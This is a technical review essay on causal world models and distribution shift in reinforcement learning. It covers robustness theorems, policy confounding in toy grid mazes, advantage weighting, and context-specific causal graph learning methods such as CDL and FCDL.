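These tests apply both shifts at once, because they make the context permanent and give the irrelevant variables values that never occurred in training. For the magnetic task, however, we can infer that the frequency shift was not the main cause. If the two colours are equally likely, at least one object is non-magnetic in three quarters of training episodes, so the context was not rare. The maximum reward per episode is 25, from at most 25 steps with a reward of at most 1 each. If the dense network had earned only 0.9 in non-magnetic episodes during training, its overall average would have been at most about 6.9, even with the maximum reward in every other episode. Its actual average was 8.4, so it must have been able to handle non-magnetic objects when the box was in a familiar position.

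So the best experimental evidence of failure concerns value shifts, while the five-step argument is about frequency shifts. The value shifts in these experiments are also extreme. A box a hundred table-widths away is more like a reading from a broken sensor than a change of room, and the results are weak evidence of how quickly performance declines under milder changes.

### More data, a larger model or the right graph

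Collecting more data from the same streets helps a learner that has too few examples of a pedestrian on green, because a million frames would contain 1,000 of them, compared with 10 in 10,000 frames. But the share is still 0.1%. If a fixed penalty on inputs made it worthwhile to ignore pedestrians at 10,000 frames, it still does at a million, unless the designer lowers the penalty as the data grow. More data from these streets also doesn't help with values that never occur there.

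Richens and Everitt discuss a learner that predicts a label from a feature. Even with unlimited samples of both from one distribution, it may be unable to tell which causes the other. Suppose the label is rain and the feature is a wet pavement. A model in which wet pavements cause rain would fit the training data as well as the correct model. If somebody then hoses down every pavement, a wet pavement is no longer evidence of rain, but a learner with the wrong model would still predict rain.

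This ambiguity mostly disappears in a factored MDP, because causes come one time step before their effects. Hwang and colleagues use this to show that the arrows there have only one possible direction. The problem of missing combinations remains, as in the town where nobody crosses on green. A hundred frames of people crossing on green would help more than another million ordinary frames.

Making the model larger is a weaker solution. A very small network can represent the four-cell driving table, so the learner's error is not due to the network's size. A larger network may fit the ten awkward frames exactly, but it could do so by memorising them without learning anything general about pedestrians. Extra flexibility may even hurt under value shifts, since a more flexible model can fit the data in more ways that go wrong elsewhere.

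The evidence doesn't settle whether a larger model would help. Hwang and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that agents without an explicit causal model have adapted to a wide range of environments and tasks. Those agents were often large, but they had also learned from very varied data, which addresses the problem much more directly than size does.

The remaining option is to give the model the correct global causal graph. This removes the clock but not the traffic light or the magnetic box. Hwang and colleagues found that a model with the true global graph also did badly in their tests under distribution shift.

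### What robustness to many shifts requires

If particular shifts expose particular gaps, an agent that does well under every shift should have few gaps left. Richens and Everitt prove a theorem of this kind. Their agent observes some variables and makes a single decision, and a known utility function determines the payoff. Each shift is a "local intervention", which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value, moving it by a constant amount or flipping yes to no. The agent must also handle random mixtures of these interventions, and it is told which shift occurred.

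According to the theorem, if the agent's policy under every such mixture is optimal, we can reconstruct from these policies the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the payoff, directly or through other variables. This includes variables the agent never observes.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a parked van hides the crossing, so the car sees a green light but not whether a pedestrian is in the road. Driving on costs 100 if there is one, and waiting costs 1. The car should wait once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.01. Now tell the car that with probability $q$ somebody will push a pedestrian into the road, and that otherwise everything is as usual. If $p$ is the usual probability of a pedestrian on green, an optimal car switches from going to waiting when

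$$q + (1-q)\,p = 0.01$$

If the car's choice switches at $q = 0.00802$, we can solve for $p$ and get 0.002, which is the rate in the driving log (10 out of 5,000 green frames). Richens and Everitt repeat this step with different mixtures until they have recovered the whole model.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the payoff.
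- At least some change in the environment's probabilities changes the best policy.
- Each variable has a finite number of possible values.
- The list of environment variables includes every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.

Even then, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, such as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but leaves its average exactly the same.

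Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. Regret is the gap between an agent's expected payoff and the best achievable one. If regret stays below a small bound under every shift, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to that bound, and some weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

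For locally spurious cues, it matters that the theorem requires an agent to be robust to many shifts, including interventions that put a pedestrian in the road whatever the light shows. No combination of light and pedestrian can therefore stay rare under all of them. A car that relies only on the light would fail under some of these shifts, so the theorem would not apply to it. The causal model that a robust agent must have learned contains both a graph and, for each variable, the probability of each outcome under every combination of its parents' values. We can use these probabilities to work out where a parent stops affecting the variable.

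The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The theorem also concerns only the agent's behaviour. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the term "world model" misleading because we can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices even if the agent has no separate component that represents the world. This distinction matters little in the pedestrian example, where safety depends on what the car does.

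The same post objects that real agents have to detect a change through their senses, while the agent in the theorem is told about it. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this point. Adapting to an announced shift is easier than adapting to an unannounced one, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one. That answers the objection to the theorem, but an agent in use still has to recognise the shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a framework for this in settings where the agent sees only part of the state. The agent jointly estimates the current state and which version of the environment it is in, and uses both to plan.

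The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment almost never holds in reinforcement learning. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) points out that a self-driving car changes which lanes are free and how other drivers behave. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption, since it mainly simplifies their proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the result that does not need the assumption and applied that version to sequential decisions.

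How much an agent has to learn also depends on how far ahead it must look. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals, but finds that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities.

No training programme covers every mixture of interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires causal knowledge, but less of it. A car could therefore perform well across changes in weather, traffic and road layout while relying only on the light, if none of those changes put more pedestrians in front of it when the light is green.

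## Spurious correlations created by the agent's own policy

Choosing its own actions may help an agent avoid these errors, because it can try an action and see what happens. Deng and colleagues note that reinforcement learning agents "can sometimes directly estimate the causal effect" of the actions their policy specifies.

To learn which features of a state matter, an agent has to compare the states it visits, because trying actions does not reveal this. A settled policy visits few states. If two variables always go together in those states, a policy that uses either one will earn the same reward. A recommender system can end up relying on headlines this way.

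*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a small example of agents that rely on the wrong variable. The state consists of two numbers, $X$ and $Z$, and $Z$ has no effect on the reward. The experiment compared SAC, which learns a policy directly, with a version that also learns a model of the environment. Both reached high rewards in training, but their policies used $Z$, and they did badly when the experimenters held $Z$ at zero. In a test further from the training conditions, the model-based agent failed completely because its reward model also relied on $Z$.

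In that example, the correlation was part of the environment. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) study correlations that exist only because of how the agent behaves, a phenomenon they call policy confounding.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small grid maze. The agent sees a signal, either green or purple, only at the start. It then has to travel right and enter the goal of the same colour, so it has to remember the signal. It can always see its own location. The reward is +1 for entering the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

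The shortest route to the green goal runs along the upper row and the shortest route to the purple goal along the lower row. The right move near the end of the maze depends on both the row and the signal:

| | Green signal | Purple signal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the upper row | carry on to the green goal | cross to the purple goal |
| Agent in the lower row | cross to the green goal | carry on to the purple goal |

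An agent that moves at random reaches all four cells. When it is in the upper row, the signal was green half the time, so entering the green goal gives an average reward of 0. Once the agent has learned the two shortest routes, it goes up on green and down on purple, so it reaches only the top left and bottom right cells. Being in the upper row now means that the signal was green. The agent can then forget the signal, continue along its current row, and still collect +1 every time.

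As in the town where pedestrians cross only when the cars have a red light, either of two variables is enough to choose the right action. Here, though, the agent's own behaviour removed the other combinations of their values.

To test for this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent in the upper row slip to the lower row, and vice versa. An agent that received the green signal now slips into the lower row, continues to the purple goal and gets a reward of −1. The goals have not changed, and the agent could have taken the same path through the original maze by moving down.

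Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such detours out-of-trajectory generalization. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee from one room and copies from another. The robot normally reaches the coffee machine through a corridor. When the corridor is blocked, it goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. The robot has visited both rooms and run both errands before, but it has never been in the printer room on a coffee errand. A wet floor would be a different kind of problem, because the robot has never driven on one.

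### Representations that work under only one policy

The formal account starts from the idea of a state representation $\Phi$, which keeps some of the variables in a state and drops the rest. In the maze, the full state is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. Let $\{s\}^\Phi$ be the set of all states that share the kept values of $s$. The representation is Markov if, for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every action $a$,

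$$R(s, a) = R(\Phi(s), a) \qquad \sum_{s'' \in \{s'\}^\Phi} p(s'' \mid s, a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s), a)$$

If two states have the same representation under a Markov representation $\Phi$, each action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same next representations with the same probabilities. The smallest Markov representation of the maze keeps the initial signal and the current location.

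A $\pi$-Markov representation has to satisfy these equations only for the states that the policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there. Under the optimal policy for the maze, location alone is enough from the first move onwards. An agent that always stays put needs no variables, since its location and reward never change.

The do-operator expresses what goes wrong. A policy confounds a representation if, for some states $s$ and $s'$ and some action $a$,

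$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or

$$\Pr{}^\pi(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s), a) \neq \Pr{}^\pi(\Phi(s') \mid do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

The left side of each inequality covers only the states that the policy visits. The right side uses the do-operator to set the kept variables to the same values, but covers every state that shares those values, visited or not. If the representation is location alone, the reward for being at the green goal is +1 on the left and either +1 or −1 on the right. This use of the do-operator is slightly unusual because it gives a set of possible values instead of a single probability or average. In effect, the condition is that the representation gives the wrong answer in some state the policy avoids.

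Suau and colleagues prove that confounding is present whenever a policy makes a necessary variable seem unnecessary. If there were no confounding, a representation that omits the variable would also be correct in the states the policy does not visit. That representation would then be Markov, so the variable would not be necessary.

The signal is a confounder in the usual sense of a common cause. It determines which goal gives the reward and, under the optimal policy, which row the agent walks along, so the row and the rewarding goal are correlated. When the ice moves the agent, it acts as an intervention on location, and the row no longer depends on the signal.

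The policy can also make a useless variable look sufficient. In another of their examples, the agent sees its location and a clock, and has to reach a goal without stepping on certain cells. If it always starts in the same place and takes the same route, the time determines its location, so the clock is a local proxy for location and the agent can choose every action by it. If something delayed the agent by one step, the agent would make its next turn one cell too early, and the rest of its route would be shifted by one cell.

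*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses a similar cue in a task where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the agent always goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a reliable sign of success, even though the water would also calm if the agent stopped anywhere else.

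Experiments on goal misgeneralization often involve correlations that the designers built into the training environment. But in the maze, the designers provided both signals and left all the paths open, and the correlation appeared only when the agent became good at the task.

### How agents learn the signal and then forget it

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. Besides the Frozen T-Maze, they used these two:

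- **Key2Door.** The agent has to collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other end. It sees its location but not whether it has the key. In the test, it starts near the door without the key.
- **Diversion.** The agent sees its column and row, so it needs no memory. The best route stays in the top row, which makes the row seem irrelevant. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

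The study compared two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO is on-policy, meaning it updates the policy using only data the current policy just collected. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps, many of which came from earlier versions of the policy.

In all three environments, PPO's return in the altered test rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route, while its return in training stayed high. DQN still performed optimally in both training and the altered test long after it had settled on the best policy. The paper plots these returns but gives no table of final values.

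Suau and colleagues checked directly whether the agents had stopped using the signal, since a fall in return doesn't prove that they had. They swapped the green signal for purple in the PPO policy's observation history in the T-Maze and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the change was on the order of a millionth. After 10,000 steps, the signal had a strong effect in the top right cell, where the agent must choose between the goals. By 30,000 steps the effect there had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared. Meanwhile, the signal's effect at the start of the maze kept growing.

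So the agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and later unlearned this. In the example of the pedestrian on green, the critical combination was rare from the start. In the maze, the agent meets all four combinations during early exploration, and two of them become rare only as its policy improves. The agent could therefore pass a test halfway through training and fail a later one.

The effect also depends on using a model that generalises between states, such as a neural network. An agent that stored a separate table entry for each state would keep its old entry for "upper row, purple signal" even if it never returned to that state. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so updates from common states can overwrite what it learned about rare ones.

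These are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues say their paper does not cover how far the problem occurs in more realistic settings, but they argue that earlier findings fit the same pattern. For example, Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions, and some agents in other games used background clouds or the game timer as cues. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), by another group, reports that well-trained simulated robots often did badly when they started from a state that a different agent had reached. This is weaker evidence for policy confounding than the swapped signals, because unfamiliar postures could cause the failure even if no variable had become a proxy for another.

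### Broader experience as a remedy

If the problem is that the agent sees too few combinations, showing it more should help. DQN's success suggests that old data can do this, but only if the replay buffer is large enough. DQN did well on the ice with a buffer of 100,000 steps, but its test return declined with a buffer of 10,000. Buffer size also mattered in the other two environments.

A replay buffer discards its oldest entries first. In these experiments, DQN gradually stopped exploring over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the small buffer therefore contained nothing from the exploratory phase, while the large one kept everything until step 100,000. If the agent never explores again, a large buffer seems likely to only delay the problem.

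Continued exploration also helped. When DQN took a random action 10% of the time, it handled the ice even with the small buffer. For PPO, Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones, and its test performance no longer declined. The route in the T-Maze is eight steps long, so about 83% of episodes would contain at least one replaced action ($1 - 0.8^8$). Random actions also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

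Another option is to vary where episodes start. The relay-race paper tried starting some episodes from states that separately trained agents had reached. *Explore-Go* (2024) varies the starting states with a single agent by beginning every episode with pure exploration. In its illustrative task, training on more of the reachable states keeps the agent from relying on a correlation between background colour and the best action. The method improved generalisation in some environments but not others, possibly because the exploration phase did not always lead to interesting new starting states.

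*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) develops the same method and notes that it works with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms, since it changes only the distribution of starting states. However, the agent needs more interaction with the environment, and exploration can be dangerous for a real car or robot. Too much noise can also change which policy is best. For example, an agent that often slips should keep further from a cliff.

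### A green light and a new car

Policy confounding can also affect a learned model of the environment, such as the traffic simulator in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, an earlier paper that Suau and Oliehoek also worked on. The agent controls the lights at one of 25 intersections. Simulating the whole network is slow, so the researchers simulated only the agent's intersection in detail and trained a neural network to predict when cars would enter from the surrounding roads.

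The training data came from a policy that switched the traffic lights at random, which causes jams, with queues that stretch back from the lights. Because of these jams, a green light predicted a new car three steps later. Presumably the queue had moved up and made room at the edge of the simulated area. A predictor that relied on the light would do well early in training but become very inaccurate once the agent had learned to clear the jams.

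Here the agent sets the light itself rather than passively observing it. The green light is arguably a real, indirect cause of the new car, but only when there is a queue, and whether there is a queue depends on the policy. The arrangement of cars on the road is a more direct indicator of whether a queue is about to move.

To fix this, the researchers left the lights out of the predictor's input and gave it only the positions of cars on the four incoming lanes, as 37 yes-or-no variables. They prove that a predictor stays valid under every policy that uses only local information, provided its inputs contain all the information in the local history relevant to the prediction. The entire history would also satisfy this condition, but a limited network with limited data might still learn the shortcut, so they preferred the smallest sufficient set of inputs.

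Agents trained in the fast simulator matched those trained in the full one in about a third of the time. But the researchers did not report a comparison with a predictor that could see the lights, so the experiment does not measure how much harm the spurious correlation would do. The harm may be modest. When the researchers replaced the learned predictor with a fixed 10% chance of a new car in each lane, the agents did equally well at one intersection and about as well at another. With a fixed 50% chance, they did worse.

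*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a related weakness in MuZero, a much more capable system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. The model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those that generated its training data, which limited how much planning could improve the agent. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions that are already likely under the current policy, and the model is more accurate for those. This would help little if something outside the agent's control forced it into unfamiliar states.

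### The advantage function

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that a standard ingredient of many on-policy algorithms already reduces policy confounding. These algorithms sample actions from the current policy and make each one more or less likely according to a weight. The weight can be the Q-value $Q^\pi(s, a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. It can also be the advantage,

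$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from the state under the policy. The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually gets. Researchers normally use it because it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

Suau explains the further benefit with a new version of Key2Door. The corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, and the agent can move left or right. It now sees whether it has the key, so it no longer has to remember. It starts in cell 2, fetches the key on the left and then heads right for the door. The reward is +1 for opening the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, with 0.01 subtracted for each step. In the test, the agent starts in cell 6 without the key. An agent that relies only on its location moves right and fails.

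An agent that always moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to cell 6, and one that takes the best action 90% of the time has it on 99.9%. This may explain why random noise did not help in the earlier version of the task. With two possible actions, replacing 20% of an optimal agent's moves with random ones still leaves 90% of its moves correct, so it would almost never reach the door without the key.

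Now suppose the agent's representation $\Phi$ drops the key and keeps only the location. Suau's theorem states that the advantage is then

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s, a) = \bigl(1 - P^\pi(s, a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\,\bigl(Q^\pi(s, a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr)$$

Here $P^\pi(s, a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often this state and action occur among all the cases that look the same under $\Phi$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average Q-value of the other cases, weighted by how often they occur. The proof takes one step. The average $V^\pi(\Phi(s))$ consists of this case, with weight $P$, and all the others, with weight $1 - P$. Subtracting it from $Q$ gives

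$$Q - \bigl[PQ + (1 - P)\tilde{Q}\bigr] = (1 - P)(Q - \tilde{Q})$$

Suppose the agent always moves right in cell 6 and has the key 99% of the time. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| In cell 6, moving right | Probability | Scaling factor $1 - P$ | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Without the key | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |

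If the weights are Q-values, each common case pushes the agent towards moving right with a weight of 1, and the rare case has no effect. Because one network handles both cases, this can also make the agent more likely to move right without the key. If the weights are advantages, 99 common cases each push towards moving right with a weight of 0.01, while the one rare case pushes against it with a weight of 0.99. These cancel exactly for a policy that sees only location. A policy that can see the key can become more likely to move right with the key and less likely to do so without it.

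The theorem is an algebraic identity with no causal assumptions, so it cannot show by itself that advantages lead agents to causal variables. As Suau acknowledges, the choice of weight would make no difference if the agent could compute its average update exactly, so any benefit must come from small samples. In a batch of 32 visits to cell 6, the chance that the agent has the key on every visit is about 72% ($0.99^{32}$). In such a batch, Q-values still push towards moving right at full strength, while advantages push only a hundredth as hard. With advantages, the agent therefore overwrites what it learned about the key much more slowly.

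This protection does not apply if the agent never reaches cell 6 without the key, because there is then no rare case to amplify. The theorem also assumes that the estimate of $Q$ reflects the full state, as it does when it comes at least partly from the returns the agent actually received. If a network estimated $Q$ from the location alone, both cases would get the same estimate and the theorem would no longer hold in this form.

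### Results, batch size and normalisation

Suau compared the two weights in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, again with 10 random seeds. PPO agents that trained with advantages did well in both the original and the altered environments, while those that trained with Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm, gave similar results. (DQN also learns Q-values, but it does not use them to weight actions that it has just sampled, so its earlier success does not conflict with this.)

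Tests that changed only the relevant variable supported the explanation. After 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, agents trained with Q-values largely ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while those trained with advantages used it throughout. After 10,000 steps in Diversion, the Q-value agents were ignoring the row.

Larger batches should help Q-value agents, since a larger sample is more likely to include the rare cases. They did help in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

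This seems to contradict the earlier paper, where PPO failed in the same three environments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suggests this happened because most implementations normalise the advantages, subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes the scaling. In the altered Key2Door environment, PPO indeed did badly with normalisation and well without it.

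Normalisation does not remove all of the scaling. In a batch with 31 common cases, each with an advantage of 0.01, and one rare case at −0.99, normalisation gives the common cases weights of about 0.18 and the rare one about −5.6, so the rare case still counts for far more than any single common case. The greater harm probably occurs in batches without rare cases, where the advantages are all close to zero and differ mainly because of estimation errors. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized updates. The agent then keeps changing when it should have almost stopped, and nothing in the batch reinforces what it learned about the key.

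Normalisation is a plausible cause of the earlier failures, but Suau did not repeat the original experiments with only that setting changed. The newer study also used a higher learning rate, reduced the step penalty in the T-Maze from 0.1 to 0.01, and made the key visible in Key2Door.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the scaling factor itself. In the T-Maze, Q-value agents ended up taking one fixed path for each signal, whereas advantage agents continued to use many paths, several of which are equally short. An agent that varies its path keeps visiting the same cells under both signals, so it has to remember the signal. Advantages might therefore help mainly by keeping the agent's behaviour varied, much as deliberate exploration does. Training both kinds of agent on the same fixed set of paths could separate the two explanations.

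No other group seems to have published a test of Suau's claim. *Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* offers some indirect support by showing that the advantage can be written using only the variables that the agent's actions affect, which is not generally possible for Q-values. But its experiments also use a toy environment, and the variables left out of the advantage are those the agent cannot control, not those that its policy has made correlated. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and says that using advantages does not guarantee a causal representation.

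## World models with a separate causal graph for each context

A model-based agent plans with a dynamics model, or world model. If the model leaves out a variable wherever it has no effect, that variable cannot mislead the model's predictions there. Hwang and colleagues' 2024 method is designed to learn where to leave out which variables. It builds on earlier models that learn one causal graph for the entire environment.

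### One graph for the whole environment

Wang and colleagues call their method Causal Dynamics Learning, or CDL. It decides on each possible arrow separately. To test for an arrow from $s_i$ to the next-state variable $s'_j$, CDL predicts $s'_j$ twice, once from the whole state and the action and once with $s_i$ left out. It then measures how much worse the second prediction is on average:

$$\text{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s'_j \mid s, a)}{p(s'_j \mid s_{-i}, a)}\right]$$

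Here $s_{-i}$ is the state without $s_i$, and CMI is conditional mutual information, which is zero if $s_i$ adds no information beyond the other variables and the action. CDL draws the arrow if the CMI reaches a preset threshold.

Wang and colleagues prove that this one comparison is enough to decide whether the arrow exists. Besides full observation and faithfulness, they assume that every variable influences its own next value and that variables do not influence one another within a time step. The last assumption rules out redundant variables, such as the position of a robot arm's hand when its joint angles are already included.

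Testing every pair of variables this way would normally take one network per pair. CDL needs only one per next-state variable, because it can leave inputs out. The network turns each input into a list of features and keeps the largest value at each position across the lists. To leave an input out, CDL sets its features to minus infinity, so they are never the largest. CDL trains each network to make three predictions together: one from all inputs, one from all inputs except a randomly chosen one, and one from the parents CDL has found so far.

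In simulations with ten coloured objects, CDL classified at least 99% of the possible arrows correctly. In a robot task its accuracy was 90%, or about 54 errors among 552 possible arrows. CDL can also direct exploration by rewarding the agent for reaching transitions that the dense model predicts better than the causal one, since this suggests that the causal graph lacks an arrow. This reward improved accuracy in the robot task only slightly, from 89.1% with random exploration to 90.2%.

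The average in the formula covers all the data, so it mixes contexts where a variable matters with contexts where it does not. In the ring of computers, suppose machine 1 is working on half of the steps where machine 2 is working. Knowing machine 1's condition then improves the prediction for machine 2 by an average of 0.155 (in natural logarithms) on steps without a reboot, but adds nothing on steps with one. If the administrator reboots machine 2 on half of these steps, the overall average is 0.077 and the arrow from machine 1 to machine 2 stays, even for the steps with a reboot.

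If the administrator instead reboots machine 2 on 99% of these steps, the average falls to 0.0015. Hwang and colleagues tried five initial thresholds from 0.001 to 0.02 when tuning CDL for their own experiments, and only the lowest would keep this arrow. The others would remove it everywhere, including on the 1% of steps where machine 1 matters. A single graph that keeps the arrow makes the opposite error, because it also includes the arrow on the 99% of steps where machine 1 doesn't matter.

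*Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (2022) introduced GRADER, a method for agents that have to reach a given goal. Like CDL, GRADER learns a single causal graph and keeps or drops each arrow for all states at once. It finds the arrows with statistical tests of conditional independence. GRADER treats choosing actions as inferring which actions the agent took, given that it reached the goal. The causal graph is also unknown in this inference problem, so the method alternates between updating its estimate of the graph and using that graph to train the dynamics model and the policy.

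### From a situation to a graph

Hwang and colleagues' method, Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning (FCDL), divides the state-action space into at most $K$ regions and learns a causal graph for each. The designer chooses $K$ but does not specify the boundaries. In the 2023 workshop version, Hwang and colleagues give the example of a lane change, whose effect on other vehicles depends on whether any are close by. A useful boundary would separate situations with vehicles close by from those without.

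For each state and action, the model makes its prediction in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, $h$.
2. The model compares $h$ with $K$ stored lists of the same length, called codes, and picks the nearest one, $e$.
3. A decoder network turns this code into a probability for each possible arrow. The model samples a graph from these probabilities and stores it as a table $A$, with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 for each missing one.
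4. To predict each next-state variable, the model masks the features of all variables that have no arrow to it.

All situations with the same code therefore share the same arrow probabilities. In the robot task with the ball and the box, one code might stand for "both objects are magnetic", with a graph that includes arrows from the box to the ball. Another might stand for "at least one object is not magnetic", with a graph that leaves those arrows out. In the second case, masking removes the box's direct influence on the prediction for the ball, whereas a dense network can only learn to cancel it.

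### The four terms of the loss

The encoder, the codes, the decoder and the predictor all train together on one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a; A) + \lambda \|A\|_1 + \|\text{sg}[h] - e\|^2 + \beta \|h - \text{sg}[e]\|^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every arrow in the graph. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that an update treats the quantity in brackets as fixed, so the third term moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The fourth term, weighted by $\beta$, moves the encoder's output towards the code. Hwang and colleagues used $K = 16$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in all their main experiments.

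Sampling a graph and assigning an encoder output to a code are both abrupt steps, which makes them hard to train by small adjustments. Each arrow in a graph is either present or absent, so the model uses a standard smooth approximation of the sampling step (Gumbel-Softmax) to learn how the arrow probabilities should change. Codes can also "collapse", meaning that many of them end up producing the same graph. To make this less likely, Hwang and colleagues update each code with a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

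The loss has no term for contexts. The model learns them because a bad division raises the loss, either by making predictions less accurate or by requiring extra arrows. If magnetic and non-magnetic situations share a region, its graph needs the arrows from the box. Without them, the model would mispredict the ball whenever both objects are magnetic. But the non-magnetic situations do not need these six arrows, so separating the two kinds of situation removes them from the non-magnetic graph without making any prediction worse.

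Finding this boundary directly lowers the loss only slightly. If three quarters of situations are non-magnetic, a perfect division lowers it by $0.75 \times 6 \times 0.001 = 0.0045$. With limited data, the division may help more, since a model with fewer inputs has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

### Two theorems about the ideal solution

The theory concerns a score that corresponds to the first two terms of the loss with their signs reversed:

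$$\mathcal{S} = \sup_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a) - \lambda\,|\mathcal{G}_z|\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the dynamics model, $z$ is the region a situation falls in, and $|\mathcal{G}_z|$ is the number of arrows in that region's graph. The score assumes the best possible parameters and averages over the true distribution of the training data.

The first theorem takes the regions as given, however someone has drawn them. For a small enough $\lambda$, the graphs that maximise the score are the true local causal graphs of those regions. The proof compares two kinds of mistake. An unnecessary arrow costs $\lambda$ and improves nothing. A missing arrow saves $\lambda$ but makes the predictions worse by a definite amount, and this amount exceeds the saving if $\lambda$ is small enough. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

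- The usual conditions for learning a causal graph hold.
- Local faithfulness holds, so each region has a unique local graph. (The proof uses this only for the regions in question.)
- The network can represent the true transition probabilities exactly and never assigns probability zero to an outcome.
- The average log-probability of the true outcomes is finite.

The second theorem covers the choice of regions. Suppose the state-action space divides into $H$ separate contexts, each with a different local graph. Suppose also that each context is canonical, meaning that no smaller context inside it has fewer arrows. If $K$ is at least $H$, then in the best solution every context is one region or a union of several, apart from sets of probability zero. The proof also assumes that a single value of $\lambda$ is small enough for every possible division. Spare codes do no harm in theory, because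 they only divide a context among several codes with the same graph.

If $K = 1$, FCDL has only one region and learns the global graph, as CDL and GRADER do. If $K$ is unlimited, every situation can have its own graph, and FCDL works like methods that infer a separate graph for each sample. Hwang and colleagues argue that such methods overfit and that nobody can tell when their graphs apply.

The theorems leave several gaps between the ideal solution and a trained model. For example, the definition of a canonical context does not suit variables that take only a few values, such as the colours in both test environments. Read literally, the second theorem therefore does not apply to either environment.

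Another gap arises because the encoder sees every variable. Suppose the outcome to predict in the four-cell driving table is the right action. With two codes, the encoder could put "green light and clear road" in one region and the remaining three cells in a second. The right action is then constant within each region, so the model predicts it perfectly without any arrows and gets the highest possible score. The graphs are useless in this case because the prediction depends entirely on how the encoder handles the light and the pedestrian.

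The theorems' assumptions exclude this case, and using few codes makes it less of a problem in larger environments. Sixteen codes can carry at most four bits, whereas the colours of ten nodes with five possible colours each amount to about 23 bits. The encoder can therefore pass on only part of the next state through its choice of code.

The theorems also don't cover situations that never occur in training. A box a hundred table-widths away has probability zero there, so even the ideal solution doesn't determine which code the model would assign to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether the encoder picks the right code in such cases.

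### Chemical: corrupted colours

In Chemical, the environment with ten coloured nodes, each node normally influences every node after it, which makes 45 arrows between different nodes. When the first node is red, the "full-fork" version keeps only the nine arrows from that node, while in the "full-chain" version each node influences only the next one. The agent has to recolour the nodes to match a target, and its reward at each step is the share of uncorrupted nodes that match.

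All the models are tested with the same planner. It samples 64 sequences of three actions, uses the model to predict their results, keeps the best 32 and samples new sequences similar to those. It does this five times before acting. The planner has access to the reward function, so the comparison measures only the quality of the dynamics models.

Wang and colleagues had tested CDL in a similar environment, but they gave the objects unfamiliar positions. Positions never affect the colours, so a model with a correct global graph can ignore them. Hwang and colleagues instead corrupted the colours, by multiplying their numerical codes by random noise with a standard deviation of 100. A global graph has to keep the arrows from these nodes, because the nodes' colours matter whenever the first node is not red.

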